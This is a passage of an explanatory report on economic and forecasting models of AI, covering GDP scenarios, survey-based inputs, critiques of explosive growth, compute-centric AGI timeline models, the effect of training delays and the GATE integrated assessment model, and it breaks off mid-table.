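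Whether workers in cognitive occupations mostly lose pay or lose jobs depends on how rigid wages are, which is also uncertain. With fully flexible wages, cognitive pay in the extreme scenario falls by 42 percent and hardly anyone in those occupations is out of work for long. With very rigid wages, cognitive pay rises slightly and 24 percent are unemployed.

### Asking the public for the pace

Korinek and colleagues also ran the model on other people's assumptions. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing routine business emails, the easiest, to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, the hardest. Others included preparing a tax return, building and maintaining a software product, and running a small online business with no employees. Respondents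 could answer that AI already can, that it will by 2027, by 2030, or later, that it never will, or that they were not sure.

The number of tasks a respondent expects by 2030 determines the affected share:

m in 2030 = (tasks expected by 2030 ÷ 8) × 0.95 × 0.62

The 0.95 allows for some cognitive work continuing in person, and 0.62 is the cognitive share of employment. The median respondent expects six of the eight tasks by 2030, which gives m = 0.44, between the substantial and extreme scenarios. The timing therefore comes from respondents' forecasts, which the model takes as given. A respondent who moves two tasks from "later than 2030" to "by 2030" raises m by 15 percentage points, and the model has no equation for testing whether AI could progress that fast.

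Four more questions supply the other inputs. The median respondent thinks that people will use AI for 40 percent of what it can do, that it cuts the time a suitable task takes by about a third, and that about half of its use will replace workers instead of helping them. The median respondent also expects a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

The model uses these answers to derive outcomes that respondents did not forecast. Across the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result is GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of results runs from 3 to 19 percent. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, gives 10 percent for the typical respondent. The two figures probably differ because of when the median is taken. Entering the five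 median answers into the equations gives about 10 percent, while calculating an outcome for each person and then taking the median gives 8.6 percent.

The public also disagrees sharply, which the median doesn't show. Thirty-nine percent expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40 percent think it never will. About 30 percent expect AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

The finding that the public expects substantial change also depends on the capability question being about other people's work. When the survey asked cognitive workers how much of their own working time goes to tasks that AI will do about as well as they can by 2030, the median answer was 27 percent, while their answers about the eight tasks imply 71 percent. Using the lower figure would put m at about 0.17, below even the modest scenario.

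### Why research adds so little

Faster research adds little to growth in this model, although it is the usual route to explosive growth. Korinek and colleagues use a semi-endogenous equation of the kind described earlier, in which ideas become harder to find. They assume that research receives a share of GDP that does not depend on AI, so AI increases research only by making the economy larger. If GDP is 5 percent higher, research spending is also 5 percent higher, and productivity growth of 1 percent a year rises to at most 1.05 percent.

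Such gains also take decades to accumulate. In the extreme scenario, research spending in 2030 is about a third higher than without AI. Keeping it at that level would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent larger.

Korinek and colleagues call these effects "likely a lower bound", mainly because new ideas in their model make people more productive at everything they do but do not enable AI to do more tasks. In the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, by contrast, automated research speeds up further research, and growth can explode. More than one of the outside economists whose comments Anthropic collected also argued that the Korinek model may underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

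Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but self-improvement enters the model only through the numbers that the user chooses, especially the gain per task. A forecaster who expects AI research to accelerate in 2028 has to estimate outside the model how much that raises m and a.

### Moll and Imas: capability without a growth explosion

Many disputes about AI and growth are really about when AI will become capable. Moll and Imas (2026) set that question aside in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They think an explosion in capabilities is already happening and will continue, but still consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, which is slightly below growth in the substantial scenario.

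They don't claim that theory forbids faster growth. An ordinary textbook model produces an explosion once machines can replace workers, because labour no longer limits output. In their view, however, such models make five assumptions that must all hold in practice:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
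- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research and development, so that technology itself grows explosively.

The second assumption concerns how statisticians calculate GDP growth: they weight the growth of each good by its share of spending. Suppose output of everything AI produces grows by 40 percent a year but accounts for only 10 percent of spending, while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent. Total growth is then 5.8 percent. As AI-made goods become cheap, their share of spending may shrink further. Moll and Imas list several things that spending could shift to, including messy jobs that resist automation, services that people value for the human relationship, and scarce physical inputs.

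The scenario model can represent part of their argument. Suppose AI could do all cognitive work in 2030, with the extreme scenario's gain per task, but people still used it for only 10 percent of instances, as in mid-2026. The productivity gain would be 0.6 × 0.62 × 0.10 × 0.80, or about 3 percent, the same as in the substantial scenario. Someone could therefore correctly predict when very capable AI arrives and still misjudge growth by a factor of several.

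Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, it would become ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This comparison helps catch careless forecasts, but it cannot settle whether growth will be that fast, since anyone who expects machines to do all work may find a tenfold increase plausible.

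Moll and Imas have also bet that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), growth must be measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such growth, which would make the bet break even at a probability of 20 percent. In the extreme scenario, Moll and Imas would lose the bet by about 2030.

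### The case against their objection

The main counterarguments predate the post. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. This is compatible with much of what Moll and Imas say, because explosive growth can be possible but unlikely within 15 years.

A more direct challenge is that growth may not need all five assumptions. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth passes 15 percent even though AI handles only 30 percent of the economy's task instances and research adds almost nothing. In GATE, growth may exceed 20 percent with 30 percent of tasks automated, and Epoch AI was surprised by how robust explosive growth was in that model. In these models, then, a year of double-digit growth does not strictly require economy-wide automation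 or explosive technology. Investment is harder to do without. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would without AI. If capital responds only a third as strongly to returns, GDP is 21 percent above its path without AI instead of 32 percent. Moll and Imas could also reply that a model in which diffusion rises from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years assumes what they doubt.

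*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast an economy without human workers could reproduce its own machines and factories. With today's production methods, and with output concentrated in the industries most important to that process, the economy could double in about a year. This weakens the claim that materials and equipment alone would keep growth in single digits. But the calculation assumes full automation and gives a maximum rate, so it doesn't show how soon such an economy could exist or whether anyone would choose to build it.

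Other economists support the third assumption. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, points out that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment. The consumer market would shrink relative to the economy, reducing the returns to AI innovation. In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), Diane Coyle objects that economic studies of AI, including the three scenarios, concentrate on supply and seldom address what the extra productivity is for. Korinek and colleagues partly concede this. Their model cannot show layoffs reducing demand and so causing further layoffs. It also leaves out demand from building data centres, so its near-term growth estimates would tend to be too low.

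More models of this kind may not help the two camps persuade each other. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey discusses a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which bottleneck tasks, or "weak links", limit growth. Coey considers it a reasonable way to measure how much past growth came from automation, but finds nothing in it specific to AI and doubts that it will persuade the optimists. Optimists expect AI to take over the bottleneck tasks too, and data on earlier machines provide little evidence about whether it will. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) similarly suggests that the disagreement comes from different starting beliefs, since the two sides stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground.

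### Restrepo's economy after AGI

Moll and Imas explicitly decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) is about that later period. Restrepo assumes that computing power keeps growing and that AGI exists, meaning that computing power can do all economically valuable work at some finite cost. He asks where the economy ends up.

The model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work (perhaps generating electricity) has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work (perhaps live theatre) is useful, but growth can continue without more of it. Since the number of workers is limited, growth eventually requires computers to do all the bottleneck work. People may keep doing some supplementary work that machines could do, if the computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

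In the long run, output then depends on computing power and labour in a simple way:

Y = A × (Q + hL)

Q is the amount of computing power, L the number of workers, h the computing power needed to reproduce one worker's work, and A the output from one unit of computing power. This version treats all workers as alike. The formula has the same form as Korinek and Suh's A(K + L), with computing power in place of capital.

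A worker earns Ah, the value of the computing power that could do the same work. A firm would not pay more, because it could use computers instead. Wages can't stay much lower either, because firms would then hire people and use the freed computing power for something else. Wages therefore don't fall to zero, but they stop rising with the size of the economy. Workers' share of income is hL/(Q + hL), where Q is computing power and hL is the amount needed to reproduce the whole workforce. The share is 50 percent when Q equals hL, 10 percent when Q is nine times hL, and 1 percent when Q is 99 times hL.

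This differs from the long run that Korinek and colleagues describe, in which capital is plentiful and productivity gains go to wages. Some human work stays scarce in their model because AI never takes over the non-cognitive occupations, whereas machines can do everything in Restrepo's. The difference comes from which tasks AI can eventually do, as it does between Korinek and Suh's bounded and endless task lists.

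Restrepo's main conclusions do not depend on when AGI arrives. They are that computers end up doing all bottleneck work, growth follows the expansion of computing power, wages approach the cost of the computing power that would replace workers, and labour's share of income approaches zero. These results do require AGI to arrive at some point and computing power to grow without limit afterwards.

How quickly the economy approaches this state depends on how fast computing power grows. In the example above, labour's share falls from 50 to 10 percent when computing power grows ninefold. That takes about two and a half years if computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, and 23 years if it grows 10 percent a year. A pension fund or a finance ministry therefore needs a forecast of computing power as well as a date for AGI.

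## Compute-based models in which spending follows a set path

In the best-known models that calculate AGI's arrival date from effective compute, effective compute grows faster as AI takes over parts of AI research. However, spending on chips and researchers follows a forecast or a simple rule, and the models include no investors who compare costs with expected returns.

### Davidson's takeoff model

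Early forecasters based their estimates on the human brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a short history. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs per second and predicted AGI in 2010, which he later revised to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a brain, added a forecast of algorithmic progress, and arrived at a median of 2050. Because nobody knew which comparison with the brain was right, Cotra gave the requirement as a probability distribution covering many orders of magnitude. In the toy model's terms, Cotra combined a distribution for M with an outside forecast of G.

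Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept the distribution for M but let G change as AI improves. In Davidson's model, AI can do some tasks with far less effective compute than it needs to do every task. One of the main inputs is therefore the gap between the effective compute needed for a fifth of tasks and the amount needed for all of them, and a wider gap makes the transition longer.

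Davidson also divides research on chips and algorithms into tasks. As AI takes over more of them, total research effort rises, and the model uses semi-endogenous growth equations to calculate how much cheaper computation becomes and how much more efficient algorithms become. Tasks that AI cannot yet do slow research, but Davidson assumes that bottlenecks slow the wider economy much more. He reasoned that billions of fast copies of the brightest minds could greatly accelerate research but, with the same technology, could not increase the supply of goods and services nearly as much.

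Spending follows a rule. It grows moderately until enough investors and governments "wake up" to AI's economic and strategic potential, and faster after that.

### One run, from inputs to date

The example below uses round numbers to show the order of the steps. Only the requirement of 10^36 operations comes from Davidson. The example begins at the start of 2022 with 10^24 operations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs then. It assumes that investors recognize AI's potential when effective compute reaches 10^26, and that AI can do a fifth of all tasks at 10^32.

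| Phase | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in computation per dollar | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wake-up, 10^24 to 10^26 | ×1.2 | ×1.35 | ×1.55 | ×2.5 | 5.0 years |
| After the wake-up, 10^26 to 10^32 | ×2 | ×1.4 | ×1.8 | ×5 | 8.5 years |
| From a fifth of tasks to all, 10^32 to 10^36 | ×2 | ×2.5 | ×4 | ×20 | 3.1 years |

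AGI arrives after 16.6 years, in the second half of 2038. In Davidson's model, the research equations determine the growth rates for hardware and algorithms, which change continuously, but the sequence is the same.

Changing one column at a time shows what the date depends on. If investors never accelerate their spending, so that it keeps growing by 20 percent a year, AGI arrives four and a half years later, in 2043, although it is no harder to build. If AI doesn't speed up research, so that the last phase continues at the pace of the second, AGI arrives 2.6 years later. Davidson repeated such runs many times with inputs drawn at random from their distributions, which produces a distribution of dates instead of a single date.

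### What Davidson left out, and what has replaced his numbers

Davidson has called the report's treatment of investment a significant weakness, because firms in the model do not choose their spending to maximise profit. In his example, AI companies capture so little of the value they create that they cannot raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after many investors have recognised AI's economic potential. The model would then predict AGI too early. GATE addresses this weakness by having investors choose how much to spend.

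The model also leaves out limits on data and represents energy and chip costs only through the trend in computation per dollar. It also assumes that when AI automates a fifth of tasks, the people who did them move to the remaining tasks at once. Davidson expects this simplification to matter more for the wider economy than for AI research, where he thinks AI is unlikely to take over whole jobs before it can do everything.

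Some readers doubted that semi-endogenous growth theory had enough evidence behind it to support a forecast. Davidson replied that he knew of no better method for forecasting progress if AI makes research inputs grow much faster than they have in the past. Extrapolating past progress works if inputs keep growing at their past rate, but it gives an underestimate if they speed up that much. He used wide ranges for the returns to research to allow for the possibility that the historical relationship between research inputs and progress will break down.

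Davidson's 2023 settings, which gave AGI in 2040, are out of date. Compute and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, entering the newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Lowering the requirement from 10^36 to 10^32 operations, as described earlier, also makes AGI arrive sooner. In the run above, lowering both the requirement and the threshold for a fifth of tasks by a factor of 10,000 moves AGI from 2038 to late 2032, even with the old growth rates.

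### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The date was closer to an assumption than a result. The team later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland explained in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that the scenario's timing matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. That median had moved later by publication, but shifting the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting. The numerical forecasts published with the scenario served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

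The model that the project released in December 2025 does calculate its dates. It tracks several milestones instead of a single AGI date:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher makes the company's human researchers unnecessary as well.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. It is the closest of the three to AGI, but it leaves out physical work.

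A smaller model of the same type makes the mechanism easier to see. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · [log(C · S) − log E])

S is the efficiency of algorithms, and S′ is the speed at which it improves. C is computing power, L is the amount of human research labour, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI does half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads around that point. The remaining letters are constants. The larger β is, the more quickly ideas become harder to find.

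The two equations form a loop. Better algorithms raise effective compute, C · S, which raises f. People then concentrate on the remaining tasks, so each gets twice as much human labour when f is 50 percent, ten times as much at 90 percent and a hundred times as much at 99 percent. This speeds up work on algorithms, which raises f again. The equations don't determine L or C, so the modeller has to supply both for every year.

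The AI Futures Project's model has more parts but draws the same line between what it assumes and what it calculates:

| Forecast outside the model | Calculated inside the model |
|---|---|
| The leading AI company's computing power in each year | Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute |
| The number of human researchers and programmers | The share of coding work that AI does |
| How much AI speeds up programmers today, and how fast this effect is growing | AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments |
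| How quickly ideas become harder to find | The overall speed of AI progress |
| How far a shortage of computing power for experiments holds research back | The date of each milestone |

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, puts the fixed forecast of computing power at growth of about 180 percent a year, or nearly a tripling, and considers it reasonable over about two years unless markets crash. Over ten years it would be much harder to defend, because investors would have seen the results of the earlier spending and changed their plans.

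### Setting the requirement without the brain

The project dropped the comparison with the brain and instead used trends in what AI can already do. At first it used METR's time horizon, which measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a person. The difficulty is that nobody knows whether AI would have to handle tasks of a month, a year or a century before a company could dismiss its programmers.

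In August 2026 the project therefore adopted "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, as its main measure. AI companies' revenue and the time horizon remain as alternatives, and each forecaster decides how much weight to give the three.

A simplified version of the uplift method uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1, and a required uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder. Raising the required uplift to 32 would delay that date by only three and a half months. If the excess doubled every three and a half months, as staff surveys at Anthropic suggested after an adjustment for one unusually strong model, the date would be November 2027. The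 main uncertainty has therefore moved from the required uplift to the present rate of progress, which employees can estimate but tend to exaggerate.

### From simulations to a forecast

The project runs the model many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges that a forecaster has chosen, and the resulting dates form a distribution. Some draws are correlated, so if AI improves quickly at coding in a run, it also tends to improve quickly at research taste.

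The forecasters then adjust the result by judgement. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. His final distribution had a 10 percent chance by mid-2027 and a 90 percent chance by 2085. Since August, the published forecasts have also been conditional on companies going as fast as the technology permits.

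In November 2026 the project had to revise the forecast without a finished new model. METR had just estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself. Even with the inputs of Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, fewer than 4 percent of the runs had shown that much acceleration by that month. The team kept only the runs that matched the estimate. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

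Filtering runs this way is valid if the model is right and only its inputs are uncertain. But when so few runs match the evidence, the model itself may be wrong, and the remaining runs would then share its faults. Lifland and colleagues accept this and discuss several possible faults without settling on one. They also tried simpler methods, most of which extrapolate a recent trend. These methods predict that the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the conclusion that it may be near does not rest on the filtered runs alone.

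All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

### How the dates have moved

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, older model | Superhuman coder (slightly stronger than an Automated Coder) | January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the assumed shape of the trend |
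| December 2025, new model | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028, previously late 2029. Lifland: mid-2030, previously early 2032 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50 percent before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All forecasters: probably in 2027 |

The first change, of about five years, came mostly from better modelling. About two years of it came from weaker effects of partly automated research. The older model had ignored that ideas become harder to find, and it contained a bug. New estimates of various inputs added about a year, and counting computing power for experiments as a separate need added about another. The last year came from lower outside forecasts of computing power and staff, not from changes to the model's equations.

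Evidence explains more of the later changes. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he requires for the Automated Coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second revision is a judgement about M, the input that these models are least able to derive.

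Over 19 months, the forecasts moved several years later and then several years earlier, so anyone relying on any one version's median would have needed a margin of error of several years.

The project also checks its forecasts by comparing events with its scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75 percent in July. At 65 percent, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November, though, the estimated acceleration due to AI, which is the scenario's most important mechanism, was five months ahead of schedule.

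### Criticisms and replies

Critics of the time-horizon method focused on the shape of the trend. The project assumed by default that each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, so that the curve eventually reaches infinity. The argument for this is that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of any length. With Kokotajlo's other inputs in December 2025, replacing this assumption with steady exponential growth moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. A reader who made the same change in the public version got 2042. Kokotajlo replied in part that the trend had recently sped up, and that with a doubling time of four months even steady growth gave 2030. The later switch to coding uplift reduced the problem, because uplift only has to rise to a modest finite level.

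ronbodkin questions whether AI will improve at every part of research equally quickly. A company can easily check whether a method that worked in a small experiment also works in a large training run, so it can train AI to predict this. Whether a better test score means a more useful or more original system is much harder to check. The project's model lets research taste improve by three standard deviations a year at the pace of progress in 2025. If the part that is hard to check improves by only half a standard deviation a year, TED-AI arrives in February 2029 in ronbodkin's version of the model instead of June 2027. The slower rate is an assumption too, but the 20-month difference shows how much depends on a skill that researchers have barely begun to measure.

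In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the November revision but not its full size. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the dates a lot. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed much of the new information months earlier in what they said about their own work.

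The project acknowledges several omissions. The model leaves out AI's ability to speed up the design and production of chips, which would bring the later milestones forward. It also assumes that data always keeps pace with algorithms, which may make the dates too early. The forecasters use their judgement to correct for both. Their judgements differ enough that in April, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the Automated Coder were two years apart, although both used the same equations.

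### What a six-week training delay does to the date

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he calls the delay "very substantial" and says the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment.

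In Korinek and Suh's model, the user would have to enter the effect of this delay by hand, for example by changing T from 5 years to 5.1. With a model that derives the date, the user can estimate the effect by running the model with and without the delay and comparing the two dates. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he says is probably a slight underestimate.

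The six-week delay sets progress back by only a few days, mainly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Researchers keep improving algorithms with the help of the models they already have, and the training run that starts in January can use those improvements. They lose only the extra help that the next model would have given them during the six weeks. If, for illustration, the next model would make research 6 percent faster than the current one does, going without it for 42 days would mean losing about two and a half days of progress. With a 20 percent difference, the loss would be about eight days.

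Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effects of both. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's model independently in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
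|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | None |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for the Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks for TED-AI | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in Lifland's case) | About 2 months for the Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5 to 5 months for TED-AI | 126 days for superintelligence |

A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with research two weeks late, so its successor is also late and then waits two weeks itself. Gould and Bostock stress that this effect is limited because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

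These estimates can be useful even if the dates are wrong. An error in the forecast of computing power, for example, affects the runs with and without the delay almost equally, so it mostly cancels out when they are compared. An error in how much AI contributes to research does not cancel, because the delay withholds that contribution. AI's contribution is also the quantity the model had most clearly underestimated three weeks earlier. The figure of two to three days is therefore better evidence that the effect is small than of its exact size.

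The result also depends on what Anthropic does with the chips that pretraining would have used. The loss is smaller if researchers run experiments on them than if the chips stand idle, because the experiments speed up algorithmic progress during the delay.

Amodei called the delay substantial, which is compatible with Lifland's estimate. Amodei was comparing six weeks with one American AI company's lead over another, which is rarely more than a few months. A company can lose much of its lead without delaying dangerous AI by more than a few days, particularly if a competitor develops it first.

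Because spending follows a set path, computing power in this model grows at the same rate whether or not Anthropic waits. In reality, releasing a product later could reduce Anthropic's revenue and the amount it can spend on chips in 2027. Competitors might raise more money to exploit the opening, or investors might conclude that the whole industry will grow more slowly. Any of these effects, which the model leaves out, could change the date by more than three days.

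## GATE, in which investment is chosen inside the model

In Davidson's model, investors follow a spending rule regardless of the returns they expect. In the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, an imaginary planner decides every year how much to invest by weighing the cost of chips and research against the value of automation. In the toy model's terms, GATE derives the yearly growth factor G and the date of full automation but still assumes the requirement M.

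GATE is an integrated assessment model, the kind climate economists use to combine a physical model with an economic one. Its three modules turn investment into effective compute, compute into automated tasks, and tasks into output, part of which is reinvested. The default values in the technical paper, *GATE*, describe the world at the start of 2025.

### From a dollar to effective compute

World output starts at $110 trillion a year. The planner can spend each dollar on consumption, ordinary capital (such as buildings and machines), chips, hardware research, or software research.

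Suppose the dollar goes to chips. At the starting price it buys hardware that performs 10^18 operations a year, but only if the planner buys slowly. A chip factory takes about two years to build, so rapid expansion drives up costs. Let Q be the computing power already installed, H the yearly operations that a dollar of chips provides, and x the new chips as a share of the installed stock. The bill is then

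chip spending = Q / (χ · a · H) × [(1 + a · x)^χ − 1]

where χ, set to 4, controls how steeply costs rise, and a, set to 2 years, reflects how long expansion takes.

| New chips in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost of each dollar's worth of chips |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1.34 |
| 30% | $2.31 |
| 100% | $10 |
| 200% | $39 |

Chips also wear out or become obsolete at 30 percent a year, so the planner pays more than twice the list price to keep the stock constant. The default stock is 10^28 operations a year. Spending $200 billion a year, roughly what the large AI firms spent in 2024, adds 128 percent to it. Spending a hundred times as much, $20 trillion a year, adds 512 percent, which is only four times as many chips.

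A dollar of research works differently. Hardware efficiency H improves according to

growth rate of H = θ · (research spending)^λ · H^(−φ) · Λ

This is the semi-endogenous equation with an added factor, Λ, the fraction of the log distance to a physical ceiling that remains. Λ falls from 1 to 0 as H approaches the ceiling. Software efficiency S follows the same equation with its own constants. By default, hardware can become at most 100,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and software at most 10,000 times.

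The returns to research spending are low. With λ at 0.14, doubling the budget raises hardware's growth rate from 27.5 percent a year to about 30 percent. The ceilings and the growing difficulty of finding ideas matter more. Once software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025, an unchanged budget yields growth of 8 percent a year instead of the initial 70 percent. (The online documentation lists higher returns to software research, which would make it about 21 percent.)

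Effective compute C changes each year by

change in C = C · (growth rate of S) − 0.3 · C + (new computing power) · S

In GATE, better algorithms improve every chip already installed, while better chip designs improve only the chips that the planner buys afterwards. The model also caps usable computing power at 2 × 10^38 operations a year because of waste heat, but the default path to full automation stays far below that.

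### From effective compute to tasks

The planner divides effective compute between training AI and running it. All training adds to one continuous run, whose size so far is C_T. Running a system for longer on a hard problem can partly make up for a smaller training run:

C* = C_T · ι^(1/m)

Here ι is the largest useful increase in running time, 100,000-fold by default, and m is 2. C* is therefore 316 times the training run.

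C* determines f, the share of tasks that AI can do. AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start, and the share does not rise until C* passes a threshold M₀. Between M₀ and M,

f = 0.1 + 0.9 · log(C*/M₀) / log(M/M₀)

The default for M is 10^36.5 operations, and the other defaults imply an M₀ of about 10^30.6. Between those two values, each tenfold increase in C* automates another 15 percent of tasks. Running time contributes a factor of 316, so full automation requires a training run of about 10^34 effective operations, compared with 5 × 10^25 for the largest run at the start.

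GATE then converts the remaining compute into "digital workers". Number the tasks from 0, the easiest, to 1, the hardest. Matching one human worker for a year on task i takes

R = 10^(15 + 9i) · max(1, C_i/C_T)^m

operations, where C_i is the size of training run at which AI can do task i without extra running time. At 2025 prices, and once training has caught up with the task, a dollar's worth of chips can run 1,000 digital workers on the easiest task, two on a task 30 percent of the way up the scale, and a millionth of one on the hardest.

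Before training has caught up, the cost can be 100,000 times higher. When AI first becomes able to do the hardest task, one digital worker needs $100 billion of chips at 2025 efficiency, or $10 million if hardware and software have together become 10,000 times more efficient. GATE's date of full automation is therefore the date when AI becomes technically able to do every task, and using it in the hardest jobs could still be far too expensive at that point.

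### Output and the planner's objective

Human and digital workers are interchangeable on any task that AI can do. If n_i workers of both kinds do task i, the economy's total labour input X and output Y are

X = (∫ n_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y = A · X^0.65 · K^0.35

K is ordinary capital and A is a constant. The parameter ρ is −0.65, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. Users can add a factor in fixed supply, such as land, but its default weight is zero.

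The planner chooses consumption, the four kinds of investment and the uses of compute to maximise

∫ e^(−(β−n)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt

where c is consumption per person, β = 5 percent is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, n = 0.25 percent is population growth, and η = 1.45 measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Consumption and investment together cannot exceed output, and training and running together cannot exceed the available effective compute.

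An investment is worthwhile if its return exceeds β plus η times the growth rate of consumption per person. The required return is 7.9 percent when consumption grows by 2 percent a year, and 34 percent when it grows by 20 percent, because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save. An expected boom therefore discourages investment, but the reward for automation outweighs this effect. Epoch AI puts the world's labour income at about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI after full automation, so achieving full automation even slightly earlier can justify enormous spending.

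GATE is solved numerically, because no formula gives the solution. The planner makes five independent choices in each of 160 simulated years, so the program has to find 800 numbers. It starts with a guess for all of them, simulates the economy, calculates the planner's objective and adjusts the numbers to improve it, repeating until further changes make little difference. The date of full automation is the first year f reaches 1 on the resulting path.

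### The default run

In GATE's default run, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027. AI investment in 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output, many times the actual amount spent. The launch post for *GATE* reports that growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent a year, and that even conservative settings provide enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin (2025) loosely put full automation in the default run at 2035 or 2040.

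A hand calculation shows why growth takes off so early. Suppose the planner spends $20 trillion a year on chips and devotes half of all effective compute to training, while hardware and software keep improving at their initial rates.

| Year | Effective compute per year | Training run so far | C*, including running time | Tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
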